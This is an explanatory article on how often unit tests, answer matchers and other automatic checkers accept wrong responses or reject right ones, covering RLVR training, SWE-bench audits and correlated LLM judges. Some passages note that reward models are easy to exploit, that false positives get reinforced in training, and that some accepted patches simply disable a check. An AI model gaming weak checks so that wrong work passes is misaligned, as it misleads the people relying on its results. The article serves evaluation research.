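# How reliable are unit tests, answer matching and other automatic checkers?

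## What is an automatic checker, and how can it be wrong?

An automatic checker is a program that reads a response to a task and either accepts or rejects it. The task might be to solve a school mathematics problem, fix a software bug, write a letter of under 200 words or prove a theorem. In research on these checkers, a large language model (a program that generates text, including code) almost always writes the responses, and it writes far more than people could mark by hand. Much of the literature calls the checker a "verifier".

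A checker is a function V(x, y) that takes a task x and a response y and returns 1 to accept the response or 0 to reject it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) also defines V*, a hypothetical checker that is always right about intended correctness, meaning whether the response does what the task's author wanted. Usually nobody can run V*, because it would cost too much or nobody knows how to write it, so V has to stand in for it.

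The two functions can disagree in either direction. Suppose a task asks for code that returns the largest number in a list, and every list in the tests is in ascending order. Code that returns the last element will pass. This is a false positive, a wrong response that the checker accepts. Now suppose the answer key has "1/2" and the response gives "0.5". A checker that compares them character by character will reject the correct response, which is a false negative.

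What counts as an error depends on what the author intended. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that if the author wants valid reasoning as well as a right final answer, then accepting a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive.

### The main kinds of checker

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A checker for code is usually a suite of such tests, and it accepts a program only if every test passes. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, checks repairs to existing software. Its grader applies the model's code change (the "patch") to a snapshot of the project. Tests that failed before the change must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass (Ding, Tong and colleagues, *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, 2026). Each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of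 work at the command line, is a folder with an instruction, a container (a sealed-off software environment) and a test script, according to Epoch AI. Some training set-ups give partial credit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which the reward is the share of tests passed. In every variant the tests cover finitely many inputs, and a program can go wrong on the others.

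Answer matching suits tasks with a short final answer, where the task's author has written a reference answer in advance. In the process described in *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), the checker extracts text from the response, normalises it (by stripping spaces, say, or rewriting fractions in one style) and compares it with the reference under some definition of equality. One checker that Xin examined first tests for identical text, then for numerical equality within one part in ten thousand, then for equality according to a computer algebra system. *Tulu 3* (2024) uses a simpler method for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and takes the last number in the response as the answer. A language model can also do the comparison, but this introduces errors of its own.

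Format checks look at the form of a response and ignore whether its content is right. They check that a reply keeps to a word limit, or that it puts its reasoning and its answer between the prescribed tags. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used a tag check in training its reasoning model, adding the format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight. In the reward table in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), a right answer earns 1.0 and good formatting earns a further 0.1, so a wrong answer in good format still earns 0.1.

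Proof checkers are arguably the most exact automatic checkers. In a system such as Lean, the author states a theorem in a formal language, the model writes a proof in the same language, and a small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. Gupta and Joshi note that the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check whether that statement expresses the problem the author had in mind.

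### What checkers are for

Checkers are most familiar from benchmarks, where a model answers a fixed set of tasks and its score is the share of responses that the checker accepts. Developers also use checkers to choose among samples. They have a model write several solutions to one problem, keep those that pass, and either deliver one of them or train another model on the collection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* summarises this step in DeepSeek's training as generating multiple solutions and keeping the correct ones. When a program does the sorting, however, the developer keeps the solutions it accepts, and some of these may be incorrect.

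Checkers also supply the reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* introduced. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. RLVR takes the score from a checker, whereas earlier practice with language models took it from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

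*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of a common version of this training in four steps. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt. The checker scores each as 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then changes the model's parameters so that responses with a positive result become more probable and the rest less so. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question. If the checker accepts 4 of the 16, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted response gets +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If one of those four is a false positive, it also gets +1.73 and the model becomes more likely to produce it again, because the training program receives only the checker's scores. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that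 what a developer can observe during such training is in general not enough to detect which accepted responses are wrong.

Developers have nevertheless tended to trust these verdicts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommended rule-based checking wherever possible because it is "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) still states that "in mathematics and code the verifier is exact". This trust is partly justified. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that neural reward models proved easy to exploit in large-scale training, and a fixed rule is harder to exploit, but that does not make it exact.

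### Where error enters

Errors occur in four places: the reference, the extraction of the answer, the comparison or test suite, and the environment where the check runs.

The reference can be wrong. If the answer key contains a mistake, even a flawless comparison will reject every correct response to that question and accept the ones that repeat the mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, had defects.

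Extraction fails when the checker picks up the wrong piece of text, or none. *Tulu 3* reports this problem on MATH, a collection of competition problems, where models often ignored the requested answer format. Replacing a single extraction pattern with a scheme that looks for the answer in three ways sometimes raised reported scores by up to 10 points, even though the models had not improved at mathematics.

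Errors can also come from the comparison itself or, for code, from the test suite. Xin rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and tested them on four checker configurations, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Xin also tested wrong answers, each off by one from the reference. Three configurations rejected them all. The fourth had a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, so it rejected every wrong answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more (10,001 differs from 10,000 by only 0.01%). Its overall acceptance rate for these wrong answers, 16.0%, doesn't show that the errors depended on the size of the reference. Egashira and colleagues would class this as a systematic error, one that depends on some feature of the task or the response. A random error affects correct responses (or wrong ones) with a fixed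 probability, whatever they contain.

The environment matters most for code, since the checker has to run something. A flaky test is one that both passes and fails on the same code, a definition that *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) takes from software engineering. Memory limits, missing packages and network rules can also change the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) ran one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict limits to 0.5% with no limits, and the score rose by 6 points. Not all 6 points are checker error, because the model works inside the same container as the tests, and with more memory it can try approaches that would otherwise crash. With three times the resources of the strict setting, infrastructure failures dropped to 2.1% while the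 score stayed within noise, since most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used the same method to reset time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, and report fewer timeouts and errors than in 3.0.

Ding and colleagues tested the check alone by re-running it on patches that had already passed. They graded 15 such patches, from a few tasks chosen because trouble was likely, with only the software packages that the reference patch needs. Six failed, and all six passed again once the packages they needed were available. In a broader sample, switching off the network changed the grading conditions for 59 accepted patches. None of them failed as a result, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. So the environment can cause correct work to be rejected, but in the broader sample this happened rarely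 if at all. Gupta and Joshi define this fourth entry point more narrowly, as access that lets the model being trained alter the checker or its surroundings.

Sometimes a checker returns no verdict because it crashes or runs out of time. Xin counts these cases separately. The configuration with the off-by-one problem gave a verdict on only 87.3% of the harmless rewrites, and all of those verdicts were right. If a pipeline needs a score for every response and records the other 12.7% as "reject", they become false negatives.

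### Measuring the errors

Every verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Response is correct | Response is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Checker rejects | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

With the letters standing for counts:

- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts.
- False-negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of correct responses that it rejects.
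- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of accepted responses that are correct.
- Youden's J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the two error rates separately because they are seldom equal in a real checker. A checker with a false-positive rate of zero is sound, and one with a false-negative rate of zero is complete. J, which Rad and colleagues credit to a 1950 paper by Youden, combines the two rates into one number. A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that accepts everything has a J of 0, because its false-positive rate is 1 and its false-negative rate is 0. A checker that decides by coin toss also has a J of 0. A checker with a negative J is more likely to accept a wrong response than a right one.

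Benchmark builders commonly test a grader by confirming that it passes the reference patch and fails an empty patch. This tests only one response from each column of the table, which is enough to catch a broken grader but provides almost no evidence about either rate.

Each of the two error rates is calculated within a single column. Precision is calculated along a row, which combines both columns, so it depends on the base rate, the share of responses that are actually correct. For example, suppose a checker with a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10% grades 1,000 responses to tasks the model gets right 30% of the time, and then 1,000 responses to tasks the model gets right 2% of the time.

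| | 30% correct | 2% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 300 | 20 |
| Correct and accepted | 270 | 18 |
| Wrong responses | 700 | 980 |
| Wrong and accepted | 35 | 49 |
| All accepted | 305 | 67 |
| Precision | 88.5% | 26.9% |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The checker is the same in both columns. On the easier tasks, nearly nine in ten accepted responses are right, and the measured score of 30.5% is close to the true score, partly because the two kinds of error happen to cancel out. On the harder tasks, almost three-quarters of accepted responses are wrong, and the measured score of 6.7% is more than three times the true score. Most of the responses this checker accepts are wrong when the base rate is below about 5.3%.

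When correct responses are rare, reducing false positives can raise precision far more than reducing false negatives. Removing every false negative on the hard tasks would raise precision only from 26.9% to 29.0%. Returning to 88.5% would require cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.24%, roughly a twentyfold reduction.

The example assumes that both error rates stay fixed as the tasks get harder, but real checkers' error rates may change. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a language model, judging answers without any reference, rejected 0.6% of correct responses in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest quarter.

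## What do "sound" and "complete" mean, and why is a checker rarely both?

According to *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), a checker is sound for a given task if every response it accepts is correct, and complete for that task if it accepts every correct response. A checker is called sound or complete without qualification only if it has that property on every task.

These sets contain every possible response, including those no model has written yet. A false-positive rate of zero on 1,000 sampled responses therefore doesn't prove that a checker is sound, because the checker might still accept a wrong response outside the sample.

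Either property is easy to get alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a bank that could stop all card fraud by declining every payment. In a useful checker, each property makes one verdict conclusive. A response that a sound checker accepts is correct, and a response that a complete checker rejects is wrong. With either checker, the opposite verdict may be mistaken.

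### How usage differs between fields

In mathematical logic, a system is sound if every statement it proves is true, and complete if it proves every true statement of the relevant kind. Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, applies the first definition to software tools, calling a tool sound if whatever it reports is true. The term causes confusion because different tools report different things. A type checker reports that a program is free of type errors, so a sound one misses none. A race finder reports that a program contains a race (a bug in which the result depends on the timing of simultaneous operations), so a sound one raises no false alarms.

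Meyer shows that the same mistake can make a tool either unsound or incomplete, depending on what the tool is used for. Suppose a tool wrongly reports that a piece of code can never run. If the tool only warns programmers about bad style, the report is a false alarm, and the tool is incomplete. If the tool is part of a compiler that deletes unreachable code, it is unsound, because the compiler will delete code that the program needs.

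| Setting | Sound | Complete | Compared with a response checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response checkers (Wilf and colleagues) | accepts only correct responses | accepts every correct response | – |
| Logic | proves only truths | proves every truth of the relevant kind | same |
| Program analysis (Meyer) | reports every error | reports only errors | same, if "no errors reported" means "accept" |
| Bug finding (SEI) | raises no false alarms | finds every violation | swapped |
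| Interactive proofs | rarely accepts a false claim | always or nearly always accepts an honest proof | same, but with probabilities |

The bug-finding row follows the coding guidelines of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University. "Positive" also changes meaning in bug finding, where it refers to a reported bug. Rejecting a good program is therefore a false positive for a bug finder but a false negative for a response checker.

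In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true by answering the verifier's random challenges. The completeness error is the probability that the verifier rejects an honest proof of a true claim. The soundness error is the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, even when the prover chooses its strategy to deceive. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes six families of tasks with soundness errors below 2⁻²³, about one in 8.4 million. Five have no completeness error, and in the sixth it is below one in ten billion.

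Some papers apply "sound" and "complete" to things other than checkers. *VerusEval* (2026) applies them to specifications, which formally state what a program should do. A specification is sound if it permits only correct input–output pairs and complete if it permits all of them. In *Grading the Graders* (2026), an answer is complete if it lists every solution. One system in that paper answered a = 2 to a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2. Substituting 2 back into the problem confirmed that it was a solution but could not reveal that 0 was missing. If a checker accepts or rejects whole answers, accepting this one is a false positive.

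### Two ideal checkers

A strict answer match accepts a response only if its final answer matches the reference character for character. If the reference is right and only the final answer matters, this checker is sound. It is also incomplete, because it rejects correct answers written in another form.

By contrast, a test suite that checks only behaviour the task requires is complete, because every correct program has that behaviour and passes. But it is unsound, because wrong programs can also pass, like the earlier one that returned the last element of a list instead of the largest.

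Real checkers fall short of both ideals. A strict match is unsound if the reference answer is wrong, and loosening the match can also make it unsound, as with the numerical tolerance that accepted answers that were off by one. A test suite is incomplete if even one test checks something the task left open, such as the exact wording of an error message. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, language models wrote extra tests to fill gaps in existing suites, but most of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference patch.

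Formal verification tools come closer to being sound. Verus, for example, checks programs written in Rust against a specification. If Verus has no bugs, every program it accepts meets the specification on all permitted inputs. But it rejects some correct programs until the programmer adds annotations, such as a statement of what stays true on each pass through a loop. Wilf and colleagues trained their model only on accepted programs, because a method that also pushes the model away from rejected ones could penalize correct programs.

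### What no checker can do

No automatic checker of programs can be both sound and complete on every task. Suppose the task is to write a program that returns 0 for every whole number n. Take any program M, and build from it a program Q that, given n, runs M for n steps and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. Q always finishes, and it is correct exactly when M never stops. A checker that gave the right verdict on every such Q would therefore determine, for every M, whether M ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

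Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result to nearly everything one might want to check. If a property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm always finishes with the right answer about whether a given program has it.

One-sided checkers are still possible. Running Q on 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually expose any wrong Q, but if Q is correct, the search never ends. A real checker has to stop at some point and either accept or reject the unfinished cases. Accepting them makes it complete but unsound, while rejecting them makes it sound but means it also rejects every correct Q that it can't prove correct some other way.

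The theorem is about checkers that must handle all programs, and it doesn't rule out checking any particular one. Meyer notes that analysers can prove termination for very large classes of programs, particularly when programmers supply hints. If a function has few possible inputs and a time limit, a checker can also try every input. A function of two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, but a function of two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests a second.

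Answer matching has a similar limit. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide whether two expressions are always equal if they may combine a variable, rational numbers, π, the natural logarithm of 2, addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. A computer algebra system that compares such expressions must sometimes fail to give an answer, or risk giving a wrong one. This rarely matters for school mathematics, because a program can always convert two fractions, or two polynomials with rational coefficients, to a standard form that shows whether they are equal.

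Even where a perfect checker exists, requiring soundness can make it much harder to find. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses a learner that has a finite list of candidate verifiers and learns from its mistakes which one is right. If the learner follows the majority of the remaining candidates, each mistake rules out at least half of them, so with 1,024 candidates it makes at most 10 mistakes. A learner that must never accept a wrong step can accept a step only when every remaining candidate accepts it. In the worst case, each mistaken rejection then rules out only one candidate, so the learner makes 1,023 mistakes.

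### When finitely many tests are enough

*Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) proved that a suitable set of tests can show that a program has no errors. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His remark is a good warning about ordinary testing, but it is not true in every case.

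Their theorem is about rules for choosing tests, such as "run every statement at least once". A rule is reliable for a program if the test sets that satisfy it either all pass or all fail. It is valid if, whenever the program is wrong, at least one test set that satisfies the rule fails. When a rule has both properties, a single passing test set that satisfies it proves the program correct. If the program were wrong, at least one such set would fail because the rule is valid, and then all of them would fail because it is reliable.

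The hard part is showing that a rule is reliable. Goodenough and Gerhart gave examples in which running every statement, or even every path through the program, was not enough. In a simpler case, a program that should return x² but returns 2x has only one path. Testing it with the input 2 runs that whole path and gives 4, which is correct, but the input 3 gives 6 instead of 9.

William Howden showed in 1976 that no algorithm can produce, for every program, a finite test set that proves the program correct if it passes. If one could, applying it to the program Q above would again settle whether M stops. A suitable test set always exists, because one input on which the program fails is enough if the program is wrong, and any set will do if it is right. But choosing the set requires already knowing whether the program is correct. Elaine Weyuker drew attention in 1982 to another assumption behind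 testing, that somebody knows the right output for each test, which may be false for a program written to compute an unknown quantity.

A finite set of tests can determine whether a program is correct if the tester knows enough about the program in advance. Suppose the task is to compute a polynomial in one variable of degree at most d, and the tester knows that the submitted program also computes some polynomial of degree at most d. Then testing d + 1 different inputs is enough. The difference between the two polynomials has degree at most d, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at no more than d points. If the two polynomials agree at d + 1 points, they must be the same. The test is therefore both sound and complete for such programs, provided the arithmetic is exact.

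If the task is to compute x², testing the inputs 0, 1 and 2 is enough to tell whether a polynomial of degree at most 2 is correct. Without the restriction on the degree, a wrong polynomial can pass. The cubic x³ − 2x² + 2x also gives 0, 1 and 4 on those inputs, but at 3 it gives 15 instead of 9.

### Random tests with a guarantee

With many variables, checking enough points to be certain takes a lot of computation. Expanding both polynomials and comparing terms may take even more. For example, a product of 50 brackets, each the sum of two new variables, expands into about a million billion terms, but evaluating the product at one point takes only 50 additions and 49 multiplications. In random identity testing, the checker therefore draws a value for each variable at random from a finite set S, evaluates both polynomials at that point and accepts if the results agree.

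Two identical polynomials always agree, so this checker has no false negatives. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits its false positives. If the polynomials differ and their difference has total degree d (the largest sum of exponents in any term), they agree at a random point with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of values in S.

For one variable this follows because at most d of the |S| values can make the difference zero. For more variables, we pick one of them, x, and write the difference in powers of x. If the highest power that occurs is k, its coefficient is a polynomial in the other variables, of degree at most d − k. The result for fewer variables shows that the random draw makes this coefficient zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If the coefficient is not zero, then once the other variables have their drawn values, the difference is a polynomial of degree k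 in x alone, which is zero with probability at most k/|S|. The difference is therefore zero with probability at most the sum of these two bounds, d/|S|.

For example, suppose a response claims that (x + y)² equals x² + y². The difference is 2xy, which has degree 2. If x and y are drawn at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99, the lemma guarantees that each trial has at most a 2% chance of missing the mistake. The exact chance is 1.99%, since the check misses it only when x or y is 0. With three independent trials the bound falls to 0.02³, or eight in a million, and each further trial divides it by 50. The checker must draw its points after the response is final, because someone who knew them beforehand could construct a wrong polynomial to fit them, as the cubic above fits x² at 0, 1 and 2.

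Adding ordinary unit tests gives no comparable guarantee. If a wrong program fails on a share f of inputs, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which shrinks geometrically at a rate that depends on f. The lemma guarantees that a wrong polynomial fails on at least 1 − d/|S| of the points, but an ordinary program has no such minimum, because a single "if" can confine the error to one input in billions. Tests that a person writes by hand also aren't random samples, and ten tests of short lists provide little evidence about long ones.

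*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) shows how much random tests can miss. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. On a million further tests, 21 of the 27 failed at least once, though 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has an 82% chance of passing 200 random tests.

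Random testing can still give an upper limit on how often a program is likely to fail. If the program passes 1,000 random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of inputs of that kind. But showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion passing tests. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

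### Combining checks

A developer with several imperfect checks can accept a response only when all of them accept it, or when at least one does. For example, three checks might each have a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 5%, with errors that are independent both among wrong responses and among correct ones.

If all three checks must accept, a wrong response gets through only when all three make a mistake, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A correct response must also pass all three, which happens with probability 0.95³, so the false-negative rate rises to 14.3%. If only one check has to accept, the false-negative rate falls and the false-positive rate rises. The last column of the table assumes that 2% of responses are correct.

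| Rule for accepting | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Youden's J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 20% | 5% | 0.75 | 8.8% |
| All three accept | 0.8% | 14.3% | 0.85 | 68.6% |
| At least two accept | 10.4% | 0.7% | 0.89 | 16.3% |
| Any one accepts | 48.8% | 0.01% | 0.51 | 4.0% |

A majority vote has the highest J, but when correct responses are this rare, requiring all three gives far better precision.

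A test suite accepts a program only if every test passes, so it is complete as long as each test is. Adding more complete tests can only reduce its false positives, but one overly strict test makes the suite reject correct programs. Many answer matchers instead accept an answer if any of several comparisons succeeds. Such a matcher is sound as long as each comparison is, and adding more sound comparisons can let it accept more correct answers. A single unsound comparison, such as the faulty numerical tolerance, makes the whole matcher unsound.

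The figures in the table depend heavily on the checks making errors independently. If all three checks accept the same 20% of wrong responses, requiring a response to pass all three leaves the false-positive rate at 20%. Partial overlap also raises the rate substantially. Suppose one wrong response in ten is subtle and passes each check 90% of the time, while the rest pass each check about 12% of the time. Each check still has a false-positive rate of 20%, but all three accept 7.5% of wrong responses, over nine times the 0.8% in the table. This happens even if the checks err independently on any given response, because the same responses are hard for all three to judge.

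Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to look for this kind of overlap. Engineers had proposed running several separately written programs and trusting the majority, assuming the programs would fail independently. The students who wrote the experiment's 27 programs worked separately, but as many as eight programs failed on the same input, and joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

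The errors of language models acting as judges overlap even more. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this is 2.18, and adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

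Choosing more varied judges helps only somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten models is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Two of the judges differed only in the random seed used in training, and their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39. The average correlation between different models' errors was still 0.24.

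## How often do unit tests accept wrong programs?

Unit tests can share blind spots too, because one person often writes the whole suite with the same cases in mind. Suppose a task asks for a function that tells whether a year is a leap year, and a model writes this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The author tests it on 2023, 2024 and 2000. The function correctly returns no, yes and yes, so the checker accepts it. But it also returns yes for 1900, which is wrong because a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The author may have chosen 2000 to test that rule, but the short rule and the full rule agree on 2000. The function is wrong for three years in every 400, so even a suite of 100 randomly chosen years would miss the error 47% of the time.

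Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, describe a real case of the same kind from SWE-bench. The task was to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. The only test for this had missing values in both. One accepted patch dropped the missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the remaining lengths differed, so it still failed when only x had a missing value.

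### Running a line does not check it

Programmers often judge a test suite by its line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. The three leap-year tests have full coverage, since the function has only one line of logic. A test that called `is_leap(1900)` and ignored the answer would also have full coverage. A test that runs a faulty line exposes the fault only if its input triggers the fault and the test compares the result with the correct answer.

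Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, measured how well coverage predicts the number of faults a test suite catches. They drew 31,000 random suites, each with 3 to 3,000 tests, from the developers' tests for five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They then planted small faults in the programs, such as a reversed condition, and counted how many each suite caught.

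Suites with higher coverage generally detected more faults, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of equal size, the correlation between coverage and detection was low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date library, controlling for suite size lowered the correlation from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, the correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and coverage type. Stricter kinds of coverage, which count the branches or combinations of conditions that the tests exercise, predicted detection no better than line coverage.

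Holmes later co-wrote a critique of this method, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They argue that coverage and suite size are so closely linked that holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection. They add that nobody builds a suite by drawing a set number of tests at random. A study of 250 Java projects, presented at the same conference as the 2014 paper, had found a strong correlation between coverage and fault detection. In Chen and colleagues' data on 231 real bugs, suites with higher coverage were also more likely to catch the bug. Researchers therefore still disagree about how much coverage adds to a count of tests as a predictor of fault detection.

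### From program repair to SWE-bench

Researchers in automatic program repair encountered this problem before language models could write useful code. Their tools searched for changes that would make a program pass its tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe two results from 2015. Qi and colleagues found that most of the test-passing patches they studied amounted to deleting the failing feature. Another group checked 84 test-passing patches by hand and could confirm only 11 as correct. These rates may not apply to systems evaluated on SWE-bench, which cannot see the tests as the repair tools could.

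Unit tests have also accepted wrong programs written from scratch. DeepMind estimated in 2022 that 62% of the solutions accepted by the tests it first collected for AlphaCode, its system for programming contests, were wrong. Generating many more tests for each problem cut this to 4%. In 2023 the EvalPlus project gave HumanEval, the set of Python exercises, 80 times as many tests and showed that the original tests had accepted wrong programs.

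### Accepted patches that turn out to be wrong

Most recent studies use SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI hired 93 developers to filter out tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. The filtering was meant mainly to stop the benchmark from rejecting correct patches, though OpenAI's later audits found that this still happened. The filtering did little about tests that were too weak to catch wrong patches.

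SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the original bug. Wang and colleagues took all 877 accepted patches from three coding systems and first ran the rest of each project's tests, excluding flaky tests and tests of coding style. Of the accepted patches, 7.8% failed at least one of these additional tests that the reference patch passed, which means they had broken something that SWE-bench doesn't test.

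They then built PatchDiff, a tool that has a language model write tests that pass with one of two patches and fail with the other. It found a test that separated the accepted patch from the reference for 29.6% of the accepted patches. These patches aren't necessarily wrong, because tasks often don't specify all of the behaviour.

The researchers read 77 of the 260 patches closely, along with the bug reports. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 certainly right, and could not decide about the other 51. One wrong patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The patch turned off the check in the mode where this error occurred, so in that mode the library would also accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. Half of the 22 wrong patches passed every test the developers had written for the project.

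A typical undecided patch addresses a crash in the plotting library matplotlib that occurred when a user saved certain figures. The patch discards the figure's link to its drawing surface on saving, and the link is still missing when the user reloads the figure. The reference patch keeps the drawing surface available. It is unclear from the bug report which behaviour the developers wanted.

Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that 11.0% of accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the three systems' scores by about 6 points. The estimate counts all 51 undecided patches as correct, and would rise to about 31% if they were all wrong. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from vague tasks, and better tests cannot remove it.

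*UTBoost* also used a language model to write extra tests, and two of its authors reviewed every case where an accepted patch and the reference patch gave different results. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with tests that were too weak, and 15.7% of the accepted patches for those tasks were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks, they found 23 such tasks, and 28.4% of the accepted patches for those were wrong.

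Some of the errors came from the grader misreading test results, which can let a wrong program through even when the suite contains the right test. SWE-bench extracts test results from a text log, and its parser misidentified tests whose log entries ran over more than one line. Fixing the parser exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified and 64 in Lite that the benchmark had counted as passing. Together, the new tests and the corrected parser exposed 345 wrong patches across the two sets.

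### Searching harder finds more

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a more aggressive method to recheck patches from the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified. A language model first writes tests for the code that the reference patch affects. It then writes plausible but wrong versions of that patch, and adds tests to reject any that still pass. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches (19.78%), including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same patches.

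Increasing coverage again led to few additional rejections. When the model wrote tests for lines its first batch had not reached, the number of tasks with a rejected patch rose only from 190 to 198. The tests aimed at wrong versions of the patch raised it to 251.

The researchers checked by hand and found 53 tasks in which the new tests were too strict, because they required some detail of the reference patch that the task didn't. The researchers corrected those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks instead would reduce the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2%.

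Even a carefully checked test can enforce a debatable requirement. In one task, from the web framework Django, the code had to pass a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 accepted patches don't, so they fail if the password has been set as a number. The original tests used only text passwords. Yu and colleagues class the 25 patches as wrong, but the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. A reader who sees no need to support numeric passwords would call the patches correct. The figure of 19.78% is the share of accepted patches that fail a stricter set of tests. The share that fail to do what the task's author wanted could be somewhat lower, or it could be higher, since the stricter tests will also have missed some errors.

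All these percentages are the share of accepted patches that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong patches that the tests accept, can be much higher. The top system in the *SWE-ABS* study passed 394 of the 500 tasks under the original tests and 311 under the stronger ones. If the stronger tests are right and the 106 attempts that failed the original tests were all wrong, the system failed on 189 tasks. The original tests accepted 83 of those failures, a false-positive rate of 44%. Precision was still 79%, because the system got most tasks right.

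### What stronger tests do to rankings

Weak tests can put a leaderboard in the wrong order because they raise some systems' scores more than others. In the *SWE-ABS* study, the top five systems lost between 12.0 and 16.6 points each under stronger tests, and their order changed.

| System | Original score | With *UTBoost* tests | With *SWE-ABS* tests | Rank, original → *SWE-ABS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
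| TRAE | 78.8% | 77.8% | 62.2% | 1 → 5 |
| live-SWE-agent | 77.4% | 76.8% | 65.4% | 2 → 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 75.6% | 61.2% | 3 → 8 |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 76.2% | 63.8% | 4 → 3 |
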